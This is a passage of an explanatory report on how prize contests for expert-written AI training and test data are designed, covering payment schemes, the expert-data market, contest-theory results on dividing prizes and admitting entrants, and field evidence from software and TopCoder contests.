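# Incentive design in paid expert contests that produce AI training data

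## Paying experts for AI data, and what makes a payment a contest

Developers of AI models pay chemists, physicians, lawyers, programmers and other experts to write training material and tests of what the models can do. Most of these experts work for an hourly rate or a fixed sum per item. Some of the data comes instead from contests, in which experts submit questions, tasks, datasets or judgments, a judge or a scoring program ranks the entries, and only those near the top earn anything. In this report, a contest is a payment scheme in which a person's earnings depend on how their entry ranks against others. The buyer is the laboratory, company or research group that runs the contest and uses the data. An entrant is an expert who takes part.

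The payment rule affects how experts work. A chemist who knows that three of twenty entries will earn money may pick different questions, work different hours and look for different shortcuts than a chemist on an hourly rate. Economists study such choices in contest theory, and platforms such as TopCoder (programming) and Kaggle (data science) have run enough contests to supply field evidence. Contests for AI data are newer, and there is less evidence about them.

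### What experts produce, and how developers use it

The simplest product is a question together with the answer that its author records as correct. This works well in mathematics, where a program can compare a model's answer with the recorded one. Most professional work has no single right answer, so experts also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good response should meet, and another model marks responses against them. A researcher at the data company Scale AI, interviewed in 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, likened this to a teaching assistant marking essays with the professor's scheme, who needs less expertise because the scheme contains it. Rubrics take a lot of labour. For HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, or nearly ten per dialogue, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*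 (2026).

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows one worker through two such jobs. In the first, several hundred people wrote sample questions for a chatbot, an ideal response to each, and a detailed list of what made the response ideal. A single task took several hours and then went to reviewers. In the second, she graded a chatbot's conversations with real users, partly on whether it followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable.

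Experts also build task environments, the settings in which a model acts during reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful strategies more likely. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the model must build a table of revenue by region from raw data. The grader compares the result with a reference solution. Experts also supply whole datasets, which they may collect and clean without writing any of the content. In red-teaming, they produce examples of model failure by deliberately trying to make a model go wrong and recording how they did it.

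Any of these can be capability data or alignment data. Capability data is meant to teach or test a skill, such as solving a chemistry problem correctly. Alignment data is meant to shape or test how a model behaves, and includes preferences between responses, judgments of conduct and examples of misbehaviour. A chemist might supply both by writing a problem about reaction rates and judging which of two replies deals better with a user who asks about a toxic compound. The judgment is harder to check than the problem, since other chemists may reasonably disagree with it.

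Test data is relevant here as well as training data because the same kinds of item serve both uses. Barber and Denain describe three uses for a single environment: reinforcement learning, testing models on benchmarks, and producing worked examples for a model to imitate. One seller estimated that requests for reinforcement learning outnumber requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one. HealthBench began as a test, but *Rubricon* (2026) also used it to train models. *GenRubric* (2026) likewise drew training questions from HealthBench and from PRBench, a collection in finance and law, after setting aside 300 questions from each for evaluation. Test sets also provide much of the public evidence on how experts respond to payment, because developers keep their training data private, while people who publish a test usually describe how they collected it.

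A question that every current model gets wrong is a good test item because it leaves room to measure progress, but it is useless at first for reinforcement learning, because if every attempt fails, the developer has no successful attempt to reinforce. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted models to succeed on at least 2 or 3 per cent of attempts. A buyer whose contest rewards questions no model can answer therefore gets something closer to test data than to training data, even if the buyer hopes to use it for both.

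### Four ways to pay for ten questions

Suppose a laboratory wants hard chemistry questions. It asks twenty chemists to write ten each, and each question takes about three hours. The budget is $54,000, or $2,700 per chemist. These invented figures make the four kinds of payment comparable.

| Payment | Terms | What one chemist earns for 30 hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly | $90 an hour | $2,700, even if the laboratory can use none of the ten |
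| Per item | $270 for each question that passes a basic check of accuracy and format | $2,700 if all ten pass, $1,620 if six pass |
| Bounty | $450 for each question that meets a published standard, for instance that two other chemists reach the same answer and no current model does | $2,700 if six meet the standard, nothing if none does |
| Contest | $30,000, $15,000 and $9,000 for the three best sets of ten | One of the three prizes, or nothing |

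Hourly and per-item pay are both flat payments, since the sum per hour or per item is fixed whatever the quality of the accepted work. On an hourly rate, the laboratory carries nearly all the risk of wasted work. If the chemist spends thirty hours on questions that turn out to be easy, she is still paid $2,700. Payment per item moves part of the risk to her, since she loses three hours' pay with every rejection. The laboratory still carries the risk that an accepted question is dull or too easy, and she gains nothing by improving a question that is already good enough to pass the check.

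A bounty is a fixed sum for any entry that meets a stated standard, with no ranking. The chemist carries more risk than under per-item pay because the standard is harder to meet, but she can estimate her chances by looking at her own work. A question that meets the standard earns $450 whatever the other nineteen chemists submit. The laboratory no longer pays for failures, though it cannot know in advance how many people will claim the bounty.

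In a contest, her pay depends on how her questions compare with those of the other nineteen chemists. Her ten questions may be as good as they would have been under the bounty and still earn nothing, because three colleagues wrote better ones. Seventeen of the twenty chemists are unpaid, so 510 of the 600 hours worked earn nothing. If the laboratory gave the whole $54,000 to the top entry, the contest would be winner-take-all and the unpaid hours would rise to 570. The laboratory knows its total cost before anyone starts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts this transfer of risk to the contestants first among the advantages of prize competitions for US government agencies.

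Buyers can benefit from contest work they don't pay for. Turing, a company that sells AI training data, pays only the top three participants in its 2026 contest, *The Frontier AI Data Scientist Challenge*. But every participant grants Turing a perpetual, transferable licence to use the submission and share it with clients, so Turing gets data from the losing entries without paying for it.

A payment scheme can combine these types. For example, a per-item rate with a bonus for the best tenth of contributors includes a contest. The type of payment can also differ along the supply chain, because laboratories often buy from a data company, which pays the experts. In *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, Surge AI offers selected laboratories a dataset to train on and charges a laboratory only if the resulting model improves on the measures the laboratory cares about. This moves risk from the laboratory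 to Surge AI, but it may not affect the experts, whose incentives depend on their own contracts. Experts on hourly contracts still bear some risk. The worker in 凤凰网's feature lost her first job when the data company suspended the project two days after she started.

### The size of the market, and the small share of contests

By late 2026 the trade in expert data was worth billions of dollars a year. Mercor, which recruits professionals and sells their work to AI developers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story. 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June and passes about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. At the June rate,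 the contractors' share would be roughly $3.7 million a day, close to The Star's figure. In November, Foody's *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) announced an investment that valued Mercor, which he co-founded and runs, at $20 billion. Its competitor Handshake built an AI data business with about $1 billion in annual revenue in little more than a year, and 60 to 70 per cent of that goes to experts, according to 虎嗅's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026).

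Advertised rates vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists offers from October of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Those are near the top of the range. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For roles open to US residents, the median was $90 in mathematics and science and the same in red-teaming and AI safety, so capability work and alignment work paid about the same. In law, medicine and finance, advertised medians ranged from $24 on the worst-paying platform to $300 on the best-paying. Advertised rates are also a poor guide to earnings. Mercor's $4 million a day comes to about $133 per contractor, or an hour and a half of work at $90 an hour.

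AI developers and their suppliers buy most expert data through flat payments rather than contests. In its *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide*, Mercor tells applicants that they will earn an hourly wage. The staffing firm HireArt (2025) describes hourly and per-task pay as the two common arrangements for data work and recommends hourly pay for generative AI tasks that require a mix of skills. Contest budgets are much smaller. CSET found 44 US federal contests between 2020 and 2025 that concerned AI or scientific data in health and the life sciences. Their prizes totaled $24.6 million, which Mercor pays its contractors in about six days. That count excludes private contests, but the ones with published prizes do not suggest a different order of magnitude.

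Three contests from 2026 show the range:

- Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a $200,000 contest on Kaggle for new tests of five cognitive abilities, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries per ability and further grand prizes of $25,000.
- Turing's challenge asked each participant to design and carry out a full evaluation of an AI agent doing data science on real data.
- DEV Community's *Join the Kaggle Benchmarking Challenge* (2026) offered $2,500, shared among five winners, for benchmarks on any subject.

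The best-documented contest for AI data is an older one, in which experts competed for prizes by submitting questions for a test called Humanity's Last Exam. There are also bounties, such as those the company Prime Intellect has offered for environments.

Buyers who pay by the hour have reason to consider these alternatives because flat payment leaves them relying on supervision for quality. A researcher at one of the newer AI laboratories told Barber and Denain that motivating contractors and checking their work was the "grunt work" of the business, and that paying people did not stop them from handing the task to a language model. In *Thomson* (2026), for example, experts wrote only within their own field, had instructions not to use language models, needed a trainer's approval before starting, and sent their submissions through a correction process. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven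 Refinement* (2026) adds that work from outside data vendors is slow and expensive and still needs extensive internal review. A contest could replace some of this supervision with the entrants' own wish to win.

### What entrants do, and what the buyer wants

Whether the promise holds depends on how entrants respond to the rules and to one another. Contest theory describes the likely result as an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no entrant would gain by changing only their own. For example, two chemists might compete for a single $3,000 prize. Each can write an ordinary set of questions, which takes $500 worth of time, or a thorough set, which takes $1,000 worth. A thorough set always beats an ordinary one, and a coin toss settles ties. If both write ordinary sets, each can expect $1,500 minus $500, or $1,000. But either could then switch to a thorough set, win for certain and clear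 $2,000. If both write thorough sets, each can expect only $500, but a chemist who switched to an ordinary set would be certain to lose the contest and $500 worth of time. The equilibrium is therefore two thorough sets, although both chemists would be better off with two ordinary ones.

A contest's rules can be judged by four outcomes, and the example already contains the first two. The first is effort, or how hard entrants work. The second is collusion. The two chemists would each be $500 better off if they could agree to write ordinary sets and trust each other to do so. The third is diversity, or how much the entries differ from one another. The fourth is gaming, which means raising an entry's score without improving the data, as when a chemist learns that the judges favour long questions and pads hers.

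How much each outcome matters depends on what the buyer wants, and buyers of AI data want at least three things. Some want the single best entry. In the contest reported in Oumi's *DCVLR Competition Results*, entrants assembled training datasets of about 10,000 examples and were ranked by how well models trained on them performed. A buyer who plans to adopt the winning recipe has little use for the one in fortieth place, and can tolerate many poor entries if one is excellent.

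Other buyers want the largest total effort because they will use every submission. A laboratory that needs criteria for 5,000 medical dialogues gains from each additional hour of careful work, whichever expert does it, and excellent criteria for one dialogue do not make up for careless work on the rest.

The third aim is the most useful collection. Here the buyer cares about coverage, so the collection should include as much as possible of the range of skills or situations that matter to the buyer. Existing tests cover occupations unevenly. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched the questions in 29 benchmarks to 923 occupations and found that only 208 had a task with at least five questions. By that measure, the benchmarks covered 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor sells data to fill such gaps, so it has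 an interest in finding them, but the difference between fields is large. The collection also needs to cover a range of difficulty. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks spread smoothly from easy to hard, so that a model always has some within its reach to learn from.

A contest can achieve the first two aims and fail the third. Suppose all twenty chemists decide that questions on the same fashionable reaction will impress the judges most, and all work hard on them. The winning set may be superb and the total effort high, but the laboratory ends up with two hundred questions about one narrow area of chemistry. A judge who scores each set separately will not notice this, because how much a question adds to the collection depends on what the other entrants have submitted.

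## How the division of prize money affects effort

A buyer with a fixed prize budget has to decide how many entrants to pay and how much to give each rank. The $54,000 in the chemistry contest could go to one chemist, to the best three or to nineteen of the twenty. In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how the organiser of a competition should divide £100 between a first and a second prize, and suggested a ratio of three to one. In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, Moldovanu and Sela (2001) considered his answer somewhat arbitrary because he had never stated the organiser's aim. They studied an organiser who wants the most total effort, and found that a single prize is best under some conditions and that several prizes can be better under others.

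### Effort, ability and luck

A chemist's place in the ranking depends on her effort, ability and luck. Effort is the work she chooses to put in, such as another hour spent checking an answer. Ability is how efficiently she turns work into quality, so an able chemist may write in one hour a question that takes a colleague three. Luck is everything else that affects her place, such as a judge who happens to dislike her topic. The buyer sees only the combined result. Once the entrants have signed up, the division of the prize money can change their effort but not their ability or luck.

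The standard model of a contest leaves out luck, so the entrant with the highest effort takes the first prize, the next highest takes the second, and so on. Each entrant knows her own ability, x, and how common each level of ability is, but not her rivals' abilities. She chooses the effort, e, that maximises her expected prize minus her cost, e/x, which she bears even if she wins nothing. Effort is measured by the quality it yields, not the hours it takes, so an entrant with ability 0.8 bears half the cost of one with ability 0.4 for the same effort.

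### A contest with three entrants

Suppose three entrants compete for a budget of 1, and each one's ability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for effort in such contests. With three entrants, the formula reduces to expressions simple enough to derive by hand.

With one prize, effort rises with ability, so an entrant of ability x wins when both rivals are less able, which happens with probability x². Let b(x) be her effort. If she instead worked as hard as someone of ability t, she would win with probability t², and the effort would reduce her payoff by b(t)/x. In equilibrium she gains nothing by copying an entrant of a different ability, so her expected payoff, t² − b(t)/x, is greatest at t = x. Setting its derivative with respect to t to zero at that point gives b′(x) = 2x². An entrant with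 no ability makes no effort, so integrating from zero gives b(x) = 2x³/3.

If the buyer instead pays two prizes of 1/2, an entrant wins one of them unless both rivals are more able, so her chance is 1 − (1 − x)², or 2x − x². Each prize is worth half as much, so her expected winnings grow at the rate 1 − t as she aims higher. The same reasoning gives b′(x) = x(1 − x), and her effort is x²/2 − x³/3.

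| Ability | Chance of winning, one prize | Effort, one prize | Chance of winning, two prizes | Effort, two prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.018 | 51% | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.083 | 75% | 0.083 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.341 | 96% | 0.149 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0.667 | 100% | 0.167 |

Across all abilities, average effort is 1/6 with one prize and 1/12 with two, so expected total effort is 1/2 with one and 1/4 with two. Total effort falls because entrants with ability above 0.5 exert less effort when there are two prizes. An entrant with ability 0.8, for example, is almost certain to win one of the two, and first place pays no more than second, so she has little reason to exert herself. Entrants with ability below 0.5 exert more effort with two prizes. At ability 0.3, the second prize raises the chance of winning a prize from 9 to 51 per cent, and effort doubles.

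A buyer who wants the most total effort should therefore offer one prize in this contest. So should a buyer who wants the best single entry, because the top entry has an expected quality of 0.33 with one prize and 0.13 with two. But suppose the buyer can use any entry with a quality of at least 0.03 and gains nothing from higher quality. With one prize, entrants need an ability above about 0.36 to produce a usable entry, and about 64 per cent of them do. With two prizes, total effort is half as large, but the required ability falls to about 0.27 and about 73 per cent of entrants produce a usable entry.

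Which division is better depends on the minimum quality the buyer will accept. An entrant with ability 0.5 produces an entry of quality about 0.083 under either division. If the minimum is below that, two prizes yield more usable entries, and if it is above, one prize does. So a buyer who needs many acceptable questions has more reason to pay many people than a buyer looking for one winning recipe. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, spread their money over hundreds of prizes.

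### Paying the entrant who comes last

In the model, giving every entrant a prize always reduces effort, because entrants respond to the gaps between prizes and not to their size. If all three entrants receive 1/3 whatever they do, nobody has a reason to work. If the buyer guarantees everyone 0.1 and leaves the winner with 0.8, the winner gains only 0.7 by finishing first. Every entrant's effort is then 30 per cent lower than if the winner took the whole prize, and total effort drops from 0.5 to 0.35.

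Liu and colleagues proved that if a contest pays the last-placed entrant anything, cutting that prize to zero increases every entrant's effort, however ability varies among them. This rules out paying for last place, including through a participation fee that comes out of the prize budget. A contest among twenty chemists could still pay the top nineteen, since the nineteenth would lose a prize by falling one place.

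### What winner-take-all depends on

Moldovanu and Sela proved that a single prize produces the most total effort for any distribution of ability, not just the even spread in the example, as long as there are at least three entrants and the cost of effort is linear or concave. The cost is linear if twice the effort costs twice as much, and concave if each further unit of effort costs less than the one before. A larger first prize makes everyone work harder, because greater ability always brings a better chance of coming first. A larger second prize encourages weak and middling entrants, but the strongest work less because they lose less by missing first place. With linear or concave costs, this drop in effort among the strongest always outweighs the increase among the other entrants.

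The proof assumes that each additional unit of effort is no more burdensome than the last, entrants know only their own abilities, entrants are neutral toward risk, the set of entrants is fixed, and luck doesn't affect the result. A contest among chemists or lawyers could easily violate all five assumptions.

#### Linear costs

Convex costs, where each further unit of quality takes more work than the last, are more plausible for expert work than linear ones. A chemist may base her first hard question on a problem she met last month, then spend several evenings in the literature making it slightly better. Convex costs weaken the case for a single prize because they hold back the ablest entrants, who are already working hardest. Moldovanu and Sela give an example with three entrants whose costs rise with the square of effort, and where the same effort costs the least able entrant at most twice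 what it costs the ablest. The best division is about 63 per cent for first place and 37 per cent for second. By their formulas, though, this yields only about 4 per cent more total effort than a single prize, so a buyer would lose little by offering only a first prize.

Convex costs do not always justify a second prize. If costs in the three-entrant contest above rise with the square of effort, one prize still produces a total effort of 0.98, compared with 0.78 for two equal prizes, and a smaller second prize does not help either. A second prize raises total effort only if costs rise faster than the cube of effort. Abilities in that contest go down to zero, so the strongest entrants account for much more of the total than they do in Moldovanu and Sela's example. The best division of the prize money therefore depends on the spread of ability as well as the shape of costs.

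#### Private ability

*Turning Up the Heat* (Fang, Noe and Strack, 2020) models a contest in which all entrants are identical, know that they are, and have convex costs. Under these assumptions, more unequal prizes always discourage effort, and the best division gives an equal prize to everyone except the person who comes last.

This is close to the opposite of Moldovanu and Sela's result because the entrants here are identical. None has an advantage that would let her keep a profit, so their combined effort is worth the whole prize budget, however the buyer divides it. A rival could beat any predictable effort by doing slightly more, so in equilibrium each entrant picks her effort at random from a range. A single prize widens that range, with more token efforts and a few enormous ones. When costs are convex, each further gain in quality takes more effort than the last, so the same total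 effort produces less quality under a single prize.

With three identical entrants, a prize budget of 1 and costs equal to the square of effort, one prize produces a total effort of 1.50 and two equal prizes produce 1.67. However, the expected quality of the best entry is 0.75 with one prize and 0.67 with two, so a buyer who wants one outstanding entry should prefer the single prize even when entrants are identical. With linear costs, total effort would be the same under any division that leaves last place unpaid.

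Baranski and Goel (2024), in *The effect of competition in contests*, connected the two settings by assuming that each entrant has one of a limited number of ability levels. With linear or concave costs, even slight private uncertainty about ability makes a single prize strictly better than any other division. This refuted an earlier conjecture that several prizes might be best. In their formula for linear costs, however, the advantage of the single prize shrinks towards zero as the ability levels converge, so convex costs could easily reverse it among entrants who are nearly alike.

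They also found that making prizes more unequal does not always increase effort, and *Optimal grading contests* (2022) contains a similar result. Suppose some of the twenty chemists are more able than the rest, with only two levels of ability, and each extra unit of effort is as burdensome as the last. Moving money from any lower prize to the first prize increases total effort. Moving money from the tenth prize to the ninth does so only if the expected share of less able chemists is no more than about 58 per cent. Above that share, the move reduces effort among the less able chemists by more than it increases effort among the others. A buyer who has decided to pay ten people therefore cannot assume that more unequal prizes will make the group work harder.

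*Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) shows how the best division of prizes among identical entrants depends on the buyer's aim. Its main example is a recommender system that rewards content creators by showing their work to users. A platform that cares only about the quality of what users see should give all the exposure to the top-ranked item, whatever the shape of costs. If it cares about the average quality of all submissions and costs are convex, it should reward everyone equally except the last. If it cares about both, the best schedule has a first prize at least as large as the others, equal prizes in the middle and nothing for last place. A laboratory that will train on every question it receives, but also hopes for a few exceptional ones, is in a similar position to the platform that cares about both.

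All these results assume costs that are convex, linear or concave throughout, but real costs may change shape. A chemist might need a full day to learn the submission rules before her questions improve at all, after which improving them is easy for a while and then hard. *Choosing your own luck* notes that in such cases the best division among identical entrants may be neither a single prize nor equal prizes for all but the last.

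#### Indifference to risk

If the whole $54,000 goes to one of twenty equally able chemists, each has a one-in-twenty chance of winning. The expected payment is $2,700, the same as for thirty hours at $90 an hour, but many people would prefer the certain $2,700. Moldovanu and Sela conjectured that several prizes would be best if entrants disliked risk enough, but did not prove it because the equilibria are hard to compute. *Effort-Maximizing Contests* supports the conjecture for contests with many entrants, where either risk aversion or convex costs can make many prizes worthwhile. With convex costs, the buyer should pay nearly everyone if the first bit of effort costs almost nothing.

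People may also mind losing more than they enjoy winning. In *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion*, Ryvkin and Wu (2026) studied identical entrants who compare each outcome with what they expected. Suppose every winner gets the same prize, worth d more than what the loser gets. An entrant who wins with probability P values her chance at [P − θP(1 − P)]d, where θ measures her loss aversion. Without loss aversion, θ is zero and the chance is worth its expected value, Pd.

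When θ is 2, the formula values a 15 per cent chance of winning at 0.15 − 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about −0.1. The likely disappointment outweighs the prize even before counting the effort of competing. The chance of winning would have to exceed one half to have a positive value. A chemist this loss-averse would therefore rather not enter the chemistry contest, where three of twenty entrants win a prize.

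Ryvkin and Wu then asked which prizes guarantee the most effort if the buyer knows only that costs are convex and not too high overall. They found that everyone except the last-placed entrant should get an equal prize. When θ is at most 1, last place should earn nothing. When θ is greater than 1, last place should earn something, and the amount should grow with loss aversion. This exception to the rule against consolation prizes arises because the payment, although it weakens the incentive to work, attracts some people who would otherwise not enter. Some people still stay out under the best schedule, because paying enough to attract everyone would leave too little to reward good work.

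#### A fixed set of entrants

Experts can also choose between contests. *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) models several buyers who announce their prizes at the same time, after which each expert joins one contest. A single prize is a buyer's best choice for a wide range of effort-based aims, including getting the most total effort or the best entry. This holds whatever the other buyers do, even if they split their money into several prizes.

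If the buyer instead wants to attract as many sufficiently skilled people as possible, the best schedule gives equal prizes to some number of top-ranked entrants. Deng and colleagues also assume that costs are linear, that entrants do not mind risk, and that every expert joins one of the contests. The last assumption leaves out the most important alternative in the market for AI data, a flat hourly wage from a company such as Mercor. An expert who values certainty may prefer that wage to any contest, especially one with a single prize. Shortlisting entrants can also change the best division, as *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found for one kind of shortlist.

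#### Luck

When luck affects the ranking, an entrant works harder only if a little more effort might move her past someone else. With a single prize, she has to pass whoever would otherwise have won. If luck usually leaves the leading entries far apart, a small improvement rarely changes the winner, so a single prize gives little incentive to make one. Prizes for lower ranks create incentives where entries are closer together.

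A buyer who knew exactly how luck affected the rankings could offer a few equal prizes at the top and choose their number accordingly. Drugov and Ryvkin (2025), in *Robust Tournaments*, looked for the prizes that protect a buyer who does not know this. Their solution pays every rank except the last and gives the winner the largest prize. The prizes are very unequal, but far less so than under winner-take-all. In a very large contest, an entrant who finishes ahead of a fraction z of the field receives −log(1 − z) times the average prize. With an average of $2,700, someone ahead of 90 per cent of the field would get about $6,200, and someone in the middle about $1,900.

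Drugov and Ryvkin calculated how much effort a buyer could lose by offering a single prize instead of dividing the money. If the cost of effort rises with its square, the loss under the least favourable kind of luck could be as high as 35.5 per cent with four entrants and 98.9 per cent with ten. The usual loss may be much smaller. These upper limits matter most when the buyer knows little about how reliable the judging is, which is more likely for judgments of a model's conduct than for mathematics problems that a program can check.

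### One prize against ten in a software contest

These models let entrants choose only how hard to work, but real entrants also choose what to attempt. A single large prize may encourage them to try a bold idea over a safe one, because second place pays no more than last. In *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) tested this in a contest they ran with the Mexican office of Thermo Fisher, a large biotechnology company. Entrants had 54 hours to develop software that would give small clinics and laboratories in Mexico access to high-quality medical equipment.

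The contest was open to staff of Thermo Fisher and other technology firms in the region and to local students of science and engineering. Of the 184 people who signed up, 93 entered alone and 91 formed 39 teams. After registration closed, the researchers randomly assigned individuals and teams to one of two prize schedules, each worth $15,000. Under one, the best entry won the full amount. Under the other, the top four entries won $6,000, $3,000, $1,500 and $900, and the next six won $600 each. Entrants competed only against others on the same schedule. Six industry experts rated the entries on novelty, functionality, ease of use, range of uses and how well they met the challenge. The researchers converted each judge's ratings into ranks so that harsh and lenient judges would count equally.

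| Outcome | Ten prizes | One prize | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who submitted an entry | 30.3% | 33.3% | 0.711 |
| Average overall rank (higher is better) | 2.428 | 2.742 | 0.227 |
| Average novelty rank (higher is better) | 2.608 | 3.208 | 0.042 |

Novelty was 23 per cent higher with one prize, a difference that chance alone would produce about 4 times in 100. The judges gave top marks for novelty to solutions unlike anything on the market and so creative that probably nobody else had thought of them. The single-prize entries did no better on the other four criteria. Graff Zivin and Lyons conclude that a large prize for the best entry inspires people to explore unproven approaches. They had predicted an effect on novelty in advance, which makes the result more credible than if they had picked out the one criterion that showed a difference afterwards. But they did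 not observe the risks entrants took, and entrants who said they liked risk did no better under the single prize than those who said they did not like it.

The single prize also did not deter people from submitting, although Fang and colleagues' result suggests that steep prizes can discourage effort. Submission is weak evidence of effort, since an entrant can submit after two hours' work or after fifty. Teams were about 50 per cent more likely to submit under the single prize, while individuals were slightly less likely to. The researchers treat that comparison as exploratory because there were only 39 teams. The main result on novelty is also based on a small sample, of about 42 entries.

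Entrants under both schedules, including the winner of the $15,000, told the researchers that they would have preferred several prizes. They learned the prize schedule only after signing up, so the experiment could not show whether a single prize would have deterred people from entering. A buyer who advertises a winner-take-all contest to busy physicians may well deter some of them. Greater novelty also does not mean that the entries were more varied as a group, because the judges compared each entry with products already on the market, and several entrants could have had the same new idea.

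## How many experts to admit, and which ones enter

A buyer also decides who may compete for the prizes. A laboratory can open its chemistry contest to anyone, cap it at twenty people, or invite two chemists whose work it knows. Adding an entrant lowers each person's chance of winning, which gives everyone less reason to work. But the buyer also receives one more attempt, so the best attempt is likely to be better.

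### Less work each, but more attempts

In a simple model of the loss of effort, a person's chance of winning equals her share of the total effort. If she spends e and her rivals together spend S, she wins the prize V with probability e/(e + S), and her expected profit is Ve/(e + S) − e. She gains by spending more until another dollar adds only a dollar to her expected winnings, which happens when VS/(e + S)² = 1. If all n entrants spend the same amount, S equals (n − 1)e, so e = V(n − 1)/n². Each entrant's expected profit is then V/n².

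The gain from extra attempts is simplest to calculate if effort plays no part. Suppose the quality of each entry is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. All n entries fall below a level q with probability qⁿ, and the expected quality of the best one works out at n/(n + 1). With a prize of $10,000, the two calculations give these figures:

| Entrants | Each spends | All spend together | Expected profit of each | Expected best of n random entries |
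|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 | 0.67 |
| 10 | $900 | $9,000 | $100 | 0.91 |
| 100 | $99 | $9,900 | $1 | 0.99 |

Total effort rises with the number of entrants, even though each of them does less. The first ten entrants account for most of the increase and most of the improvement in the best entry.

Both effects appear together when effort consists of making attempts. Suppose each chemist drafts questions of random quality, at a cost of $100 a draft, and submits her best one. Every draft is equally likely to be the best, so her chance of winning equals her share of the drafts, and the formula for effort applies. Two chemists write 25 drafts each, ten write nine each, and a hundred write about one each. The winning question has an expected quality of 0.98 or 0.99 in all three cases, but the average quality of the submitted questions drops from 0.96 with two chemists to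 0.90 with ten and 0.50 with a hundred. Admitting more chemists therefore doesn't hurt a buyer who wants only the winning question, but a buyer who plans to train on every submission gets many more questions of much lower average quality.

Economists used to recommend restricting entry to research contests, sometimes to just two competitors, since two are enough to create rivalry. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, showed that whether this advice holds depends on what the buyer wants. If only the best submission matters, open entry is always best for problems that people solve by trial and error or where entrants cannot predict the buyer's taste. It is also best for problems that depend on expertise, provided differences in expertise matter enough compared with effort. If the buyer wants the highest average quality, open entry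 is not best for any of these problems.

Quality has no upper limit in their model, so each doubling of the number of random attempts raises the expected best quality by the same amount. In the table, the gains soon run out because no entry can score above 1. A buyer hoping for a rare, exceptional entry therefore has more reason to admit many experts than the table suggests. But the attempts have to be independent, because ten chemists who all adapt the same textbook problem give the buyer little more than one attempt.

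### Evidence from 9,661 programming contests

TopCoder holds regular contests in which programmers have 75 minutes to solve three problems. Software tests each solution, and correct solutions earn more points the sooner they are submitted. TopCoder divides the entrants, usually several hundred, into "rooms" of at most twenty. Everyone gets the same problems but competes for rank, and for any cash, only within their own room.

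*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) uses this arrangement to compare groups of different sizes working on the same problem. It covers 645 problems from 2001 to 2007 and 9,661 contests, counting each room's work on each problem as one contest. Almost all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people. Room size varied for reasons unrelated to the problem, because entrants could not always be divided evenly into rooms of twenty and some who registered did not turn up. The analysis also adjusts for the skill ratings of the people in each room.

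Each additional competitor lowered a room's average score by 4.63 points. The average was about 283, so going from 15 competitors to 20 would lower it by roughly 8 per cent. Scores near the top fell further, by 9.39 points at the 90th percentile, but the best score in the room fell by only 0.88 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The chance that a newcomer would produce the best solution seems to have made up for most of the effort lost to discouragement. Otherwise, the best score should have dropped along with the others near the top.

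Boudreau and colleagues observed scores, not effort, so the fall in scores may have other explanations. For example, competitors could win points by finding errors in each other's code, and larger rooms had more people looking for them. But scores from before this error-finding stage fell by almost the same amount, 4.68 points. Scores also fell by a similar amount, 5.74 points, in contests with no cash prize, so competition for rank alone was enough to produce the fall.

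The balance between the two effects depended on the problem. TopCoder's staff label each problem with one or more of 16 areas of knowledge, such as geometry or sorting. Problems in a single area can usually be solved by a standard method. In one, contestants had to calculate how many playing cards it would take to build an overhanging bridge of a given length, and 82 per cent of the 264 submissions were correct. Problems that combine areas are less predictable. One, about passing and shooting in a basketball game, drew on geometry, graph theory and mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 66 submitted a solution and 47 got it right.

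| Effect of one more competitor | All problems | One area of knowledge | Several areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | −4.63 | −8.07 | −2.32 |
| Best score | −0.88 | −5.46 | +2.19 |

More competition made the best solution worse on single-area problems and slightly better on the others. The difference between the two kinds of problem is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2.19-point gain on the other problems is less certain, and the true effect could be zero. Even so, a buyer of AI data could reasonably expect additional entrants to be more likely to be worth having for open-ended tasks, such as inventing a question unlike any that exists, than for routine ones, such as writing marking criteria to a template. It is unclear how far this holds for contests with hundreds of entrants, because the rooms were so similar in size.

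### Stronger and weaker entrants

An average can hide opposite responses. In the winner-take-all model with abilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, an entrant of ability x makes an effort of (n − 1)xⁿ/n when there are n entrants. Doubling the field from three to six changes effort as follows:

| Ability | Effort with three entrants | Effort with six entrants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.013 |
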